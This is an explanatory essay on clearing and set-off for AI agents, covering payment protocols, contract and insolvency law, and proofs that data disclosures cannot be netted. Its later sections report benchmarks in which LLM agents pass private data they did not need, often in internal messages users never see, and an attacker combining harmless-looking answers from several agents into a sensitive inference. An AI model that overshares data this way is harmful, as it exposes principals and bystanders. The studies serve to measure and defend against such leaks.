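# Exposures between AI agents that cannot be netted or offset

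## Clearing, netting and the transactions of AI agents

A clearing house stands between parties who owe one another money and reduces both what they have to pay and what they could lose. Banks set up the early ones. Seven Scottish banks founded one in Edinburgh and calculated their net balances daily, and as early as 1826 the banks of northern England met weekly to exchange the drafts they held on one another and settle only the differences (Banque de France, 2023). Clearing houses now do similar work for shares, commodities and derivatives, and the modern kind, the central counterparty, also guarantees the trades.

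AI agents have begun to trade with one another too. An agent is a program that takes a goal from a person or organization, its principal, and plans and carries out the steps with little supervision. The principal bears the legal consequences. Clearing is an obvious model for making these trades safer. According to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), participants at a June 2026 meeting suggested that agents making larger payments should carry insurance or post a stake, much as clearing systems require.

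An agent can hurt another agent or its principal in ways other than leaving a bill unpaid. It may also hold their data, or have done something on their behalf that nobody can reverse. "Exposure" here means what a party stands to lose through another party's act, failure or knowledge, whether or not the loss is in money.

### The work of a clearing house

A central counterparty becomes a party to every trade it clears, usually by novation. Novation replaces the contract between buyer and seller with two new ones, one between each of them and the central counterparty. The buyer and seller then no longer have rights against each other (Steigerwald 2013, *Central Counterparty Clearing*).

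Netting reduces many obligations to the balance between them. Novation makes this easy because it gives every member the same counterparty, the clearing house, which can subtract what it owes a member from what that member owes it. *Central counterparties*, a Bank of England primer by Rehlon and Nixon, describes three banks that owe £8 million, £10 million and £6 million around a circle. Clearing reduces the most that any one bank could lose from £10 million to £4 million.

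In exchange, the clearing house guarantees that it will perform its side of a trade even if the member on the other side has failed. It collects collateral, called margin, to cover that risk. Initial margin is a deposit sized to the riskiness of the trade. Variation margin is a payment, often daily, that members make when their contracts lose value. If a failed member's margin runs out, the clearing house typically uses that member's contribution to a common default fund, then a slice of its own capital, and then the other members' contributions. Rehlon and Nixon report that initial margin was enough for the UK clearing houses when Lehman Brothers and MF Global failed. But clearing houses collapsed in Paris in 1974, in Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and in Hong Kong after the crash of 1987. Steigerwald warns that clearing concentrates risk in one institution without eliminating it.

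A clearing house's membership rules determine who may submit trades and on what terms. Members usually have to pay into the default fund before they can clear trades, and the clearing house can limit how much risk each one takes. It also has a record of every trade its members submit, whereas traders in an uncleared market see only their own contracts. But Steigerwald points out that members may lend to one another outside the system, and clearing does not make those debts any less opaque.

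A clearing house can perform some of these functions without the others. According to the Banque de France, the clearing house that the Chicago Board of Trade created in 1883 called for margin and settled contracts without ever becoming a party to them. So a body can hold collateral, admit members and keep records even where it cannot novate contracts, which matters when the exposures are not in money.

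### Three agents and $2,400

Suppose that agent A buys stock for a shop, agent B sells for a wholesaler and agent C books deliveries for a carrier. A owes B $900 for goods. B owes C $800 for haulage. C owes A $700 for the use of the shop's loading bay. (Strictly, the three principals owe the money, but it is simpler to speak of the agents.)

The three parties' gross debts total $2,400. The debts run one way around a circle, so bilateral netting, which offsets what two parties owe each other, removes none of the total. Multilateral netting, which offsets debts among more than two parties, removes most of it.

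If a clearing body stands between the three agents, novation first replaces their three debts with six, since A owes the clearing body $900, the clearing body owes B $900, and the other two debts are split the same way. The clearing body then nets each agent's two positions into one. A owes $900 and is due $700, so it pays $200. B is due $900 and owes $800, so it receives $100. C is due $800 and owes $700, so it receives $100. A's single payment of $200, which the clearing body splits equally between B and C, discharges all the debts.

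The gain goes beyond convenience. If A collapsed before paying, B in the uncleared circle could lose $900 while still owing C its $800. With clearing, the shortfall is $200 and it lands on the clearing body, which could have asked A for $200 of margin beforehand. (This assumes that the law lets A's $700 claim count against its $900 debt.)

But the three agents also exchanged information. A gave B its demand forecast so that B could plan its stock. B gave C its customers' addresses so that C could deliver to them. C gave A its route capacity so that A could time its orders.

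| Agent | Owes | Is due | After netting | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 to B | $700 from C | Pays $200 | Demand forecast, to B |
| B | $800 to C | $900 from A | Receives $100 | Customer addresses, to C |
| C | $700 to A | $800 from B | Receives $100 | Route capacity, to A |

All three disclosures remain after A has paid its $200, even though they form a circle just as the debts do. B still has the forecast and can raise its prices just before a week when A is bound to run short. A still knows how full C's lorries are and can bargain accordingly. C still has the addresses, and if it leaks them, much of the harm falls on customers who were not party to any of the three deals.

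These exposures also run in the opposite direction from those created by the debts. A creditor is exposed to its debtor, so B depends on A for the $900, while A depends on B over the forecast. Novation does not help A here. The clearing body can replace A as debtor because $900 from any solvent payer is as good to B as $900 from A, but it cannot replace B as the one who knows the forecast, since B would still know it.

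### How agents transact in late 2026

Agents pay through protocols, which are shared rules for messages between a buyer's and a seller's software. The best documented is x402. An agent requests something from a web server, such as a page of market data, and the server returns a price with the status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent repeats the request with a signed authorization to pay, and an intermediary called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain and pays the fee. The payment is nearly always in USDC, a digital token that tracks the dollar.

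Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses the separate problem of verifying that a user authorized what the agent is buying. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) lists two other protocols, one from OpenAI and Stripe for purchases inside a chat and one from Stripe and Tempo for payments between machines. The protocols can work together. In a demonstration mentioned in Clifford Chance's notes, an agent used AP2 to discover what it wanted and x402 to start the payment.

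Most of what agents exchange is not payment. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) describes how Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different vendors coordinate their work, and how the Model Context Protocol gives agents a standard way to access outside data and tools. A forecast like A's would travel in such messages, and the blockchain records the $900 but not the forecast.

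Agents also delegate work to other agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes a chain in which one agent buys market data from a second, asks a third for analysis, pays for execution and stores the audit trail with another service. Each of these may in turn depend on a model, wallet or cloud provider that someone else controls. The chain adds a few more monetary debts, but it also means that A's forecast may reach parties A never dealt with and cannot name. Participants in the June roundtable thought such inadvertent sharing was harder to control than deliberate sharing, and noted that no recognized legal framework yet covers delegating payment authority to an AI agent.

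It is hard to say how much of this goes on, and the headline figures are misleading. The most careful count is in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which examined x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most of them. It found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million in the 280 days to 23 June 2026, an average of about 32 cents each. In 21.2% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a fully closed loop. Another 63.8% moved between wallets in a single linked cluster, which might be one operator inflating its numbers or a platform moving its own customers' funds. The study does not distinguish between these. Only 15% reached anyone outside such a cluster. By value, independent trade was between $187,861 and $20.3 million, and on-chain data cannot narrow the range.

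Hodge, writing for the analytics firm TRM Labs, counted $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains from May 2025. Screening out self-payments and other suspect flows left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents rather than ordinary scripts. He admits that his test may be too strict, because it treats an agent that repeatedly buys one service at one price as a script. Other totals are much larger. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment of the same technical form in August, and almost all of that sum went through a single bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. None of these counts includes purchases that agents make by card or inside closed platforms, so they measure only one visible channel of agent commerce.

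The scope for netting depends more on the pattern of payments than on their volume, and the evidence on that pattern is discouraging. Ling and colleagues measured how often a payment link in one direction is matched by one in the other, and found a value of 0.025 on a scale where 1 means that every link runs both ways. Money flows from many payers into a few hubs, and a fifth of the payments go to recipients who never pay anyone. Circles like that of A, B and C are therefore rare in present agent payments. In its basic form, x402 also settles each purchase as it happens, which leaves no debts to net.

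Two newer arrangements let payments accumulate. *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* (Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the buyer sets funds aside and sends the seller a signed voucher with each request. Each voucher states the running total, which the seller later collects in one transaction. Because all the payments go from buyer to seller, combining them does not reduce the amount due.

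The other arrangement is true multilateral netting. Circle's *How batched settlement works* explains how the company's Gateway service collects authorizations, computes the net change in every participant's balance and applies all the changes in one blockchain transaction. If A, B and C had paid through it in a single batch, the chain would show A down $200 and B and C up $100 each, as in the example. But Gateway locks a buyer's money as soon as the authorization arrives, and sellers cannot spend what they receive until the batch settles, so the three agents would need $2,400 on deposit between them. Netting here saves only transaction fees, because the deposits have already dealt with the risk that somebody fails to pay.

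### The question for everything that is not money

Clearing already suits the money that agents owe one another, though they owe little so far and prepayment removes much of the risk. It is much less clear how clearing could help with other exposures, such as the risk that an agent deletes records that have no backup, breaks a promise not to resell what it learned, or spreads a false report that drives away a supplier's customers. Which of these can an opposite exposure reduce, as it can reduce the dollars owed, and which are like the forecast, which B keeps whatever anyone pays or reveals in return? Where an exposure cannot be offset, how much protection can a clearing body still give by holding margin and settling contracts, as the Chicago clearing house did in 1883 without becoming a counterparty to any trade?

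## When two obligations cancel

Set-off is a party's legal right to cancel a debt it owes another party against a debt that party owes it. If a shop owes a wholesaler $900 and the wholesaler owes the shop $700, either can set off the two debts, and the shop then owes $200. Zimmermann (2012), in *Set-Off*, calls this both a payment and a kind of self-help enforcement. A party that sets off collects what it is owed without going to court or asking the other side's permission. The law therefore attaches conditions, so that the other side gets as much from the cancellation as it would from payment.

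### The conditions in Article 8.1

Article 8.1 of the *Principles of International Commercial Contracts* briefly states the conditions under which two obligations cancel. The Principles are model rules that parties can adopt for their contracts, and some arbitrators also apply them. The latest edition is UNIDROIT (2016), from the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law in Rome. UNIDROIT (2026), a paper for the institute's governing council, mentions that translations of that edition are still in progress.

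The two parties must owe each other, each in the same capacity. In one example from the official commentary, a company sells machinery for 600,000 yen to a buyer that has sold goods for 500,000 yen to the company's subsidiary. The buyer cannot set off the two sums, even if the company wholly owns the subsidiary, because the subsidiary is a separate legal person.

The circle of debts among agents A, B and C does not meet this condition, because no two of them owe each other. Whether the condition is met also depends on which principal an agent was acting for. If one software company runs purchasing agents for two shops, a wholesaler cannot set off what it owes the first shop against what the second shop owes it, even if the same program placed both orders.

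The parties must also owe each other money or "other performances of the same kind". One money debt can cancel another, and an obligation to deliver grain can cancel an obligation to deliver the same kind of grain. Some legal systems require the obligations to be fungible, meaning interchangeable unit for unit. *Set-Off* (Jauffret-Spinosi, 2001), a draft chapter for the Principles, defines fungible things as those that can replace each other without harm.

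The final text is looser than that. According to UNIDROIT, two obligations to deliver wine from the same vineyard but different years may be of the same kind, although they are not fungible. In another example, one supplier delivers 1,500 tonnes of crude oil a month by pipeline and another delivers 1,000 tonnes a week by road. Their oil has different origins and is not quite alike, but if they owe each other oil, they can set off those obligations because buyers could put either to the same use.

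Two obligations of equal value generally do not cancel unless they are also of the same kind. Ordinary shares and redeemable preferred shares in the same company are of different kinds, even if the parties once agreed to accept payment in shares of equal value. Cash and securities are also of different kinds, but the commentary allows a party to set off one against the other if the securities are easily convertible and no agreement requires a specified form of payment. It makes the same exception for foreign currencies. Both exceptions depend on a market in which one obligation can be valued in terms of the other. A cork producer that owes $200,000 for wine therefore cannot set off the 100,000 "livros" that the winemaker owes it for corks, because the livro is not convertible and nobody can readily establish its value in dollars.

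A personal obligation can never be of the same kind as another type of obligation. The commentary gives no example, but a portrait promised by a particular painter would be one. Some of the most important promises between agents look personal in this sense. For example, A wants B, and nobody else, to keep quiet about the forecast that B holds.

The amount must also be certain. Suppose someone sells a yacht for €300,000 and is also liable to the buyer for a tort (a civil wrong). Both accept that the buyer suffered harm, but the damages and the price cannot cancel until somebody fixes the amount of the damages. This condition will exclude many of the harms that agents do to one another, since the parties usually dispute the size of the harm.

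The rule is less strict when both obligations come from the same contract. In another of the commentary's examples, a carrier claims 35,000 roubles for transporting turkeys and admits that a hundred of them died through its fault. The customer can set off the loss at once because it is easy to estimate. Similarly, if agent C damaged B's goods in transit, B could deduct the loss from the $800 it owes for haulage.

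Finally, the other party's debt must be due. A party may pay its own debt early if the contract allows it, but it cannot force the other side to pay early. A wine buyer who has until 30 October to pay can set off on 10 October if the seller's debt to the buyer is already due. The buyer sets off by giving notice, which reduces both debts by the amount of the smaller one.

### Agreement, German law and insolvency

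Parties who do not meet these conditions can still agree to cancel their debts. They can make the cancellation automatic on set dates, and more than two parties can join, which is how A, B and C could net their circle of debts. Zimmermann gives two common forms, the current account that two parties balance periodically and the multilateral settlement that banks use. Such an agreement easily solves a problem of timing or the lack of a debt in the opposite direction, but it cannot make different things interchangeable. If one party owes oil and the other owes grain, they can release each other, but then neither gets what it bargained for.

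National laws set different conditions for set-off. The German Civil Code also lets a party set off debts of the same kind by a simple declaration, but it does not require their amounts to be certain. As Jauffret-Spinosi explains, a German judge can assess a disputed cross-claim, so the yacht's buyer could declare set-off and leave a court to fix the damages. The code also backdates set-off, treating the debts as having ended when they could first be set off, whereas under the UNIDROIT rules they end on notice. If two debts could first be set off in March and a party declared set-off in June, interest would run until June under the UNIDROIT rules but only until March in Germany. Zimmermann traces the backdating to a medieval misreading of Roman law.

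He adds that most European systems refuse set-off against a claim that arises from deliberate wrongdoing. Under such a rule, a company that had its agent steal a rival's data could not reduce the damages it owes by the amount of the rival's unpaid invoices. The UNIDROIT rules contain no such exclusion.

In England the conditions change once a company is in liquidation. Under rule 14.25 of *The Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016*, the sums that the company and a creditor owe each other from their mutual dealings must go into one account, and the creditor can claim only the balance. The account includes future debts, debts that depend on some later event, and amounts that can be ascertained only "as a matter of opinion". Damages like those in the yacht sale therefore need not wait for a final figure, because the liquidator estimates them. The parties cannot opt out, according to the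 Insolvency Service's *Right of set-off* (2014), a manual for the officials who handle insolvencies.

English law is much stricter about requiring both debts to be between the same two parties. The manual describes a bankrupt who owes a builder for work and is owed money by the builder's wife. Nobody can set off the two debts, even if everyone agrees to it, because a private agreement would then override the rule that creditors share a bankrupt's assets equally.

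This matters for the three agents if A fails and English law applies. With no clearing body, A's liquidator collects the full $700 from C, and B has to claim its $900 alongside A's other creditors. An agreement among the three to net their debts might not help B, for the same reason that the wife's consent does not help the builder. If novation had already made the clearing body A's only counterparty, A's debt and its claim would be mutual, and the clearing body would claim only the $200 balance. The clearing body would have to take on the debts before it had notice of a pending winding-up petition, because rule 14.25 excludes obligations that a creditor incurs after such notice.

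Novation therefore creates the mutual debts that the law requires, and it also makes the subtraction easier. Zimmermann objects that set-off favors one creditor by shrinking the assets left for the others, who had no easy way to see that creditor's advantage. When he wrote, France, Belgium and Spain allowed set-off in insolvency only between connected claims, which would be a problem for agents that trade across borders.

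### Why numbers cancel and sets do not

Apart from the legal details, netting has two mathematical requirements. The exposures must share a unit so that they can be added, and each exposure must have an opposite so that the two add up to zero.

Debts can be recorded as signed numbers so that opposite debts cancel. If A owes B $900, B's account with A stands at +900. If B also owes A $900, that debt counts as −900 and the balance is zero. With more parties, each one's net position is the total it is owed minus the total it owes. The net positions always add up to zero, because each debt is added to the lender's position and subtracted from the borrower's. In the circle of three agents, the net positions are −200, +100 and +100.

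Jauffret-Spinosi reasoned that set-off should also leave the parties as they would be if each had paid the other. Money debts pass this test, since two parties who pay each other $900 end up with what they had before.

What an agent knows behaves more like a set of facts than like a number. Learning adds facts by union, written ∪, which combines everything in two sets into one. The counterpart of zero is the empty set, ∅, because adding no facts changes nothing. Could some set Y cancel a set X, so that X ∪ Y = ∅? Learning the same facts twice adds nothing, so X ∪ X = X, and from this it follows that

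X = X ∪ ∅ = X ∪ (X ∪ Y) = (X ∪ X) ∪ Y = X ∪ Y = ∅.

If the union of X and another set is empty, X must have been empty from the start, so no non-empty set has an inverse under union. An agent may delete a file, and a forecast goes out of date, but a disclosure in the other direction causes neither.

Promises that restrict behavior have the same defect in reverse. Let U be everything an agent is free to do. A promise to stay within a smaller set P leaves it only P, and a second promise to stay within Q leaves the intersection P ∩ Q, the actions that both promises allow. The counterpart of zero is now U, since a promise that permits everything rules nothing out. The proof above works again with ∩ in place of ∪ and U in place of ∅. A further promise can never give back an option that an earlier one removed. (The other party can release the agent from its promise, but a release is not an opposite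 promise.)

Keeping score can easily hide this problem. Suppose a clearing body awarded an agent one point for every disclosure it made and deducted one for every disclosure it received. A gave its forecast to B and received C's route capacity, so A's score is zero. B and C also score zero. But B still knows when A will run short of stock. The points cancel because they are numbers, but this does not remove the exposures they represent. Pricing each disclosure in dollars would hide the problem in the same way, unless somebody actually owed those dollars.

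### Cancelling, compensating and hedging

People use "offset" for different operations. Cancelling an obligation ends it without performance. Compensating for a harm gives the injured party something, usually money, because the harm has already happened. Hedging a risk means taking a second position that should gain if the first loses.

In another case from the UNIDROIT commentary, a shipping company asks a customer for €10,000 in freight but already owes that customer €10,000 for damaging an earlier cargo. The customer sets off the two sums, so neither owes the other anything. Set-off cancels the duty to pay compensation, but the cargo is still damaged. If the company had instead leaked the customer's client list, the two debts could still cancel while strangers went on reading the list.

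A hedge reduces a risk but leaves the obligations in place and adds an exposure to the party that sells it, whereas netting removes an exposure. Suppose A fears that B will use the forecast to add $1 to the price of each of 1,000 units. A could buy a contract from a fourth party, D, that pays $1,000 if the price goes up by that much. D's payment would cover the increase, so A would lose only the cost of the contract. But B would still know as much as it did before, and if D failed to pay, A would bear the whole loss.

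Hedging and compensation may be useful, and agreed damages can turn some harms into money that can be netted. But none of these undoes the underlying disclosure or damage, so a clearing body that counted them as cancellation would understate exposure.

### What agents can net in kind

Money is the simplest case, and stablecoins such as USDC come close to it. Circle's Gateway service already nets balances in USDC. It is less certain that one company's token can be set off against another's, or against ordinary dollars. The UNIDROIT commentary does not mention stablecoins, but its treatment of convertible securities suggests that set-off would be possible as long as the two are easy to exchange and no contract requires one in particular. An agreement would be safer, and could also cover what happens if one token stops trading at a dollar, since the two could then no longer replace each other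 without harm.

Compute credits, which entitle the holder to processing time, can net in kind if their terms match. If A owes B 500 hours on a given chip from a given provider and B owes A 300 identical hours, A need only supply 200. Hours on different generations of chip do not match, though they could perhaps be netted if either chip would do the job. Timing matters more than it does for money, because an hour of computing next month is no use to an agent that has to finish a job tonight.

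Obligations to provide standardized capacity can cancel in the same way. If one haulier owes another 40 pallet spaces and is owed 25 on the same route and day, they can reduce this to the first owing the second 15. Under English law they would need an agreement to do this, because ordinary set-off covers only claims to money, as Zimmermann notes.

Suppose A has promised B a demand forecast, and B has promised A a year of sales records. Each dataset costs $500. The prices cancel, so neither party pays, but both must still deliver. If they cancelled the deliveries too, neither would get the data it was promised.

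| What A and B owe each other | If both perform | If the obligations cancel |
|---|---|---|
| $500 each | Each has the money it started with | The same |
| 500 identical compute hours each | Each has the hours it started with | The same |
| A's forecast for B's sales records | Both hold both datasets | Each holds only its own |

Netting two obligations to deliver data serves no purpose even when the datasets are identical. If A and B owed each other copies of the same file, each would already have the file it was due to receive. Standard licenses can be netted because they are rights that the parties can count. A firm that owes another firm ten seats on a database and is owed six identical seats can hand over four.

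Disclosures that have already happened are even less suited to set-off. Once A has given B its forecast, no delivery remains to cancel, though B may still owe A a duty to keep the forecast secret. If B had also told A a secret, they could agree to cancel their duties of secrecy, and each could then publish what the other had disclosed. This would increase the exposure of both, because the duties protected their secrets. Cancelling a debt, by contrast, ends the creditor's exposure, because the creditor was exposed only to non-payment.

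## Data disclosures and leaked information

Suppose that B responds to A's demand forecast by telling A its own wholesale costs. A can now bargain better, which may make up for some of what it loses when B raises its prices. But, as the proof about unions showed, the reply does not take the forecast away from B. (A could threaten to publish the costs if B misused the forecast, but then the costs would serve as security for a promise.)

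The proof treated knowledge as a set of facts, so it left out partial disclosures. Many messages make a secret easier to guess without stating it. Information theory can measure these too, and the result is the same.

### Measuring what messages reveal

Let S be a secret, such as the week in which A will run short of stock. If each of the next eight weeks is equally likely, B's uncertainty about S is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions would identify the week. Let Y₁ be a message to B. The mutual information I(S; Y₁) is the average amount by which Y₁ reduces B's uncertainty about S. If Y₁ reveals only whether the shortage falls in the first four weeks or the last four, I(S; Y₁) is 1 bit.

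When B receives a second message, Y₂, the chain rule gives the total:

I(S; Y₁, Y₂) = I(S; Y₁) + I(S; Y₂ | Y₁)

The left side is how much the two messages together reveal about S. The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is how much Y₂ adds for someone who already has Y₁. If Y₂ tells B whether the week's number is odd or even, it adds another bit, and the total is 2 bits. If Y₂ only repeats Y₁, it adds nothing, and the total stays at 1 bit.

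The last term is never negative, because extra information cannot, on average, make B more uncertain. Another message therefore never lowers the total, whoever sends it. B's own messages to A add nothing to what B knows about S, since B composes them from what it already has.

The rule holds only on average. If A tells B to expect a shortage in week 3 and later admits that it used bad data, B becomes less certain. But B may have raised its prices in the meantime, and the correction came from A, not from anything B disclosed. The rule also requires that B keep the first message, which an agent designed to forget would not do, and that B know how reliable A's messages are. A could exploit the second requirement by sending false forecasts as decoys, but B could then no longer plan its stock.

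The number of bits leaked also does not measure harm. One bit can reveal whether a company is about to be sold, while a thousand bits of old weather readings may harm nobody.

### Harmless disclosures that combine

A message can reveal more to someone who already has another one. Suppose A buys for two shops, North and South. Each is equally likely to be short of stock or to have a surplus, independently of the other. If one is short and the other has a surplus, A moves goods between them and does not need B. Otherwise A has to deal with B, and it wants to hide this because B would drive a harder bargain if it knew.

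| North | South | Does A need B? |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | Yes, to buy more |
| Short | Surplus | No |
| Surplus | Short | No |
| Surplus | Surplus | Yes, to take goods back |

If B learns only that North is short, or only that South is short, the chance that A needs B is still 50%. If B learns both, it knows that A has to buy. Each message alone reveals 0 bits about whether A needs B, but together they reveal 1 bit, which is the whole secret. Two agents, one at each shop, could each check their own message, correctly find it harmless, and still together reveal the secret.

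*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyzes a rule that caps the mutual information between each agent's output and that agent's secret. When agents work in sequence and each reuses the previous one's output, all of them can stay within their caps while the system as a whole leaks much more.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether language models notice such combinations. They wrote 119 scenarios in which several defending agents each hold a table that reveals little by itself. In one scenario, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second can match them to purchases, and the third holds insurance claims that link products to health conditions. An attacker that questions all three can learn that a customer called John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol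 test. John has no diagnosed heart condition, but the attacker can infer that he is probably checking himself for heart trouble.

The defenders had to block conclusions like this one but still answer questions that led to harmless ones. In the simplest setup, each defender reasoned step by step about its own table. In another, each defender also had a list of sensitive combinations and a record of past questions, and tried to estimate what the attacker already knew. In a third, the defenders pooled their records of questions and answers, and any one of them could veto a reply. Each cell below gives the share of sensitive cases in which the attacker failed completely, followed by the share of harmless cases in which the questioner got the right answer.

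| Defending model | Own table only | Estimates attacker's knowledge | Pooled records and veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% / 68.9% | 88.8% / 57.1% | 86.5% / 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% / 65.9% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 89.9% / 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% / 63.6% | 94.2% / 61.6% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Defenders that pooled their records refused fewer harmless questions than defenders that each had to infer what the attacker knew, presumably because seeing the others' earlier answers left less to infer. But even the best combination of model and method blocked the sensitive question and answered the harmless one in only 61.8% of matched pairs.

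Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for what to ask and whom, so their results approximate the most that such an attacker could learn. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, searched for combined leaks in office tasks where nobody had arranged for the fragments to fit together. They made 179,098 checks of single channels, pairs of channels and pairs of agents. An automated judge flagged 550 possible cases, but the researchers rejected all of them on inspection. Agents can therefore leak a secret in harmless pieces, but such leaks may be rare unless someone sets out to collect the pieces.

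### Why privacy losses add up

Differential privacy is a way of limiting what combined releases can reveal. It suits statistics about many people, such as the average order in B's customer data. The publisher adds random noise so that no one person's record makes much difference to the result. Let M be the noisy release, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them includes a certain person's record. The release satisfies differential privacy at level ε (epsilon) if, for every set of possible results E,

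P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ E)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with the person's record as without it.

Under the basic composition rule, the epsilons of separate releases add. Ten releases at 0.5 have a combined bound of 5, so together they can multiply an observer's odds by at most e^5, or about 148. If an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain customer is in B's data, one release could raise that to at most 1.6%, but ten could raise it to as much as 60%.

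This is a worst case, and the ten releases may reveal much less. Mathematicians have also proved tighter bounds for long series of releases. But epsilon is never negative, so no release can offset an earlier one. B could cap the total and stop publishing at the cap, which would prevent new disclosures but not cancel old ones. Noise also doesn't help with most of what A, B and C exchange; for example, C needs the exact address to make a delivery.

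### What agents pass to one another

Agents also disclose information their tasks do not require. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical scenario, the agents can see 29 private fields but need only three. The researchers ran the scenarios on five models from 2024, both with a single agent and with a coordinator that delegated to a worker, and obtained 4,979 usable pairs of runs. They counted a leak whenever a field that was not permitted appeared, even in paraphrase.

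With two agents, messages between them leaked data in 68.8% of runs, and the final output leaked data in 27.2%. With a single agent, the final output leaked data in 43.2% of runs. The final output therefore leaked less often with two agents, but data also leaked through messages that users do not see. In 41.7% of runs, the agents leaked data internally but the final output was clean. In one workflow, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that contained no leaked data after sending the patient's complete medical record to another agent. Leakage between agents also differed greatly by model, occurring in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large.

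Half the scenarios included an attack, but the rate in those without one was 69.3%. This suggests that attacks do not help explain the 68.8% rate, although El Yagoubi and colleagues partly attribute it to them. The agents passed on more information than they needed to. Whether this does harm depends on who receives the information. The benchmark counts oversharing even between agents of the same hospital, and its designers do not claim that each case is a breach. But if the receiving agent belonged to another company, the same message would create an exposure between two principals.

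Filtering can prevent some of these leaks. In a smaller test, a prototype that masked unneeded fields cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4% of runs, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Filters that inspected only the final output did not reduce leakage in internal messages.

**Network shape.** Adding members to a clearing house usually lets more debts cancel. Adding agents to a network gives a secret more places to go. Ogundoyin and Ikram took 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios and ran them in six arrangements of two to ten agents. The share of scenarios with at least one unauthorized disclosure barely moved, staying between 60.6% and 62.8%. What changed was who received the data. Agents that the arrangement had added, and that had no permission to see the data, received it in 34.4% to 38.6% of scenarios when seven agents formed a star around one coordinator. When the seven formed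 a hierarchy, the figure was 49.9% to 52.2%. (With two agents it was zero by construction, because there was nobody extra to tell.)

An earlier benchmark, *Topology Matters* (2025), tested deliberate extraction by planting synthetic personal data in the agents' memory and measuring how much leaked over up to ten rounds. Ogundoyin and Ikram report that more data leaked when the network was denser or more centralized, and when the attacker was closer to its target.

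The shape of a network does not predict leakage well by itself. When Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same scenarios in eight software frameworks for building agents, the leakage rate ranged from 0.29% in Google's framework to 43.38% in AutoGen. Part of the difference may come from how each framework passes information between agents. In AutoGen, an agent has to restate a secret for it to spread further, and in the hierarchy, secrets reached the added agents in 34.0% of runs when at least one was in direct contact with the agent that first had the data, but in 2.8% when all of them were further away. In LangGraph, which keeps a shared record of the work, distance made little difference.

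Models also differed in what they forwarded. Gemini-3.7-Flash seldom forwarded account numbers or dates of birth, but it forwarded confidential strategies in 27.6% of cases and criminal histories in 63.6%. A's forecast looks more like a strategy than an account number, so a model that handles identifiers carefully might still forward the forecast.

Longer conversations give an agent more chances to disclose information. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,410 pairings of agents that each had about 147 facts about a fictional user. One agent contacted the other for a purpose such as negotiating with a landlord, and GPT-5 judged which facts were inappropriate to share. Without privacy instructions, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking disclosed about 1.6% of the inappropriate facts in one-turn conversations and about 4.9% in six-turn ones. With an instruction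 to respect privacy, the increase was only about half. Qwen3-8B-Thinking leaked about as much in one turn as in six, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed below 1%.

The models that shared more of the information the task required also leaked more unnecessary information. Most of the leakage came early, peaking in the first turn or two. Ogundoyin and Ikram saw a similar pattern in longer exchanges, where about 60% of first-time disclosures in messages, outputs and logs came between the first and third turns. A clearing body that waited for a pattern of leaks before stepping in would be too late to protect much of the data.

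**Human and machine recipients.** Models may also leak more personal data when the prompt says that the recipient is a machine. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, gave four models the same private records and privacy policy and changed the sentence describing the recipient. Of the plain-text responses, 83.3% leaked personal data when the recipient was a human and 94.8% when it was an AI agent. When the models had to answer in JSON, a format that programs often use to exchange data, the rates were almost the same, at 82.6% for a human and 83.1% for an AI agent.

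The higher leakage to agents may come more from the technical setting than from the requester being a machine. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, the model leaked an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an agent, and the difference between the engineer and the agent could easily be due to chance. A similar check on Llama 3.3 70B did not confirm any effect. The leak rates are very high because the requests pressed for private data. In a test without such pressure, 12% of responses leaked data.

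None of these figures gives the probability that a deployed agent will leak A's forecast. The researchers used synthetic or anonymized data, and most of the tests placed all the agents inside one organization, with no rival companies that had contracts to enforce or reasons to pry. Many of the models tested are also well behind those in use in late 2026. A real deployment may have filters that the tests left out, or may keep logs for years, which short simulations do not capture. The experiments do show that agents can overshare without being attacked, but measuring how often this happens in business would require records from live systems.

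### Revocation, expiry, deletion and return

Some disclosures later lose some or all of their effect. Revoking a leaked credential comes closest to undoing one. Suppose A accidentally sends B the key to A's ordering account, then cancels the key and gets a new one. B still knows the old key, but it no longer works. If nobody used it before A cancelled it, A is back where it was, apart from the trouble of replacing the key and perhaps some doubt about whether anyone used it.

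If B copied A's order history before A cancelled the key, revoking the key does not delete the copy. Revocation works only because the key is an arbitrary string that is valuable as long as a server accepts it, so a patient's leaked diagnosis cannot be revoked and replaced in the same way.

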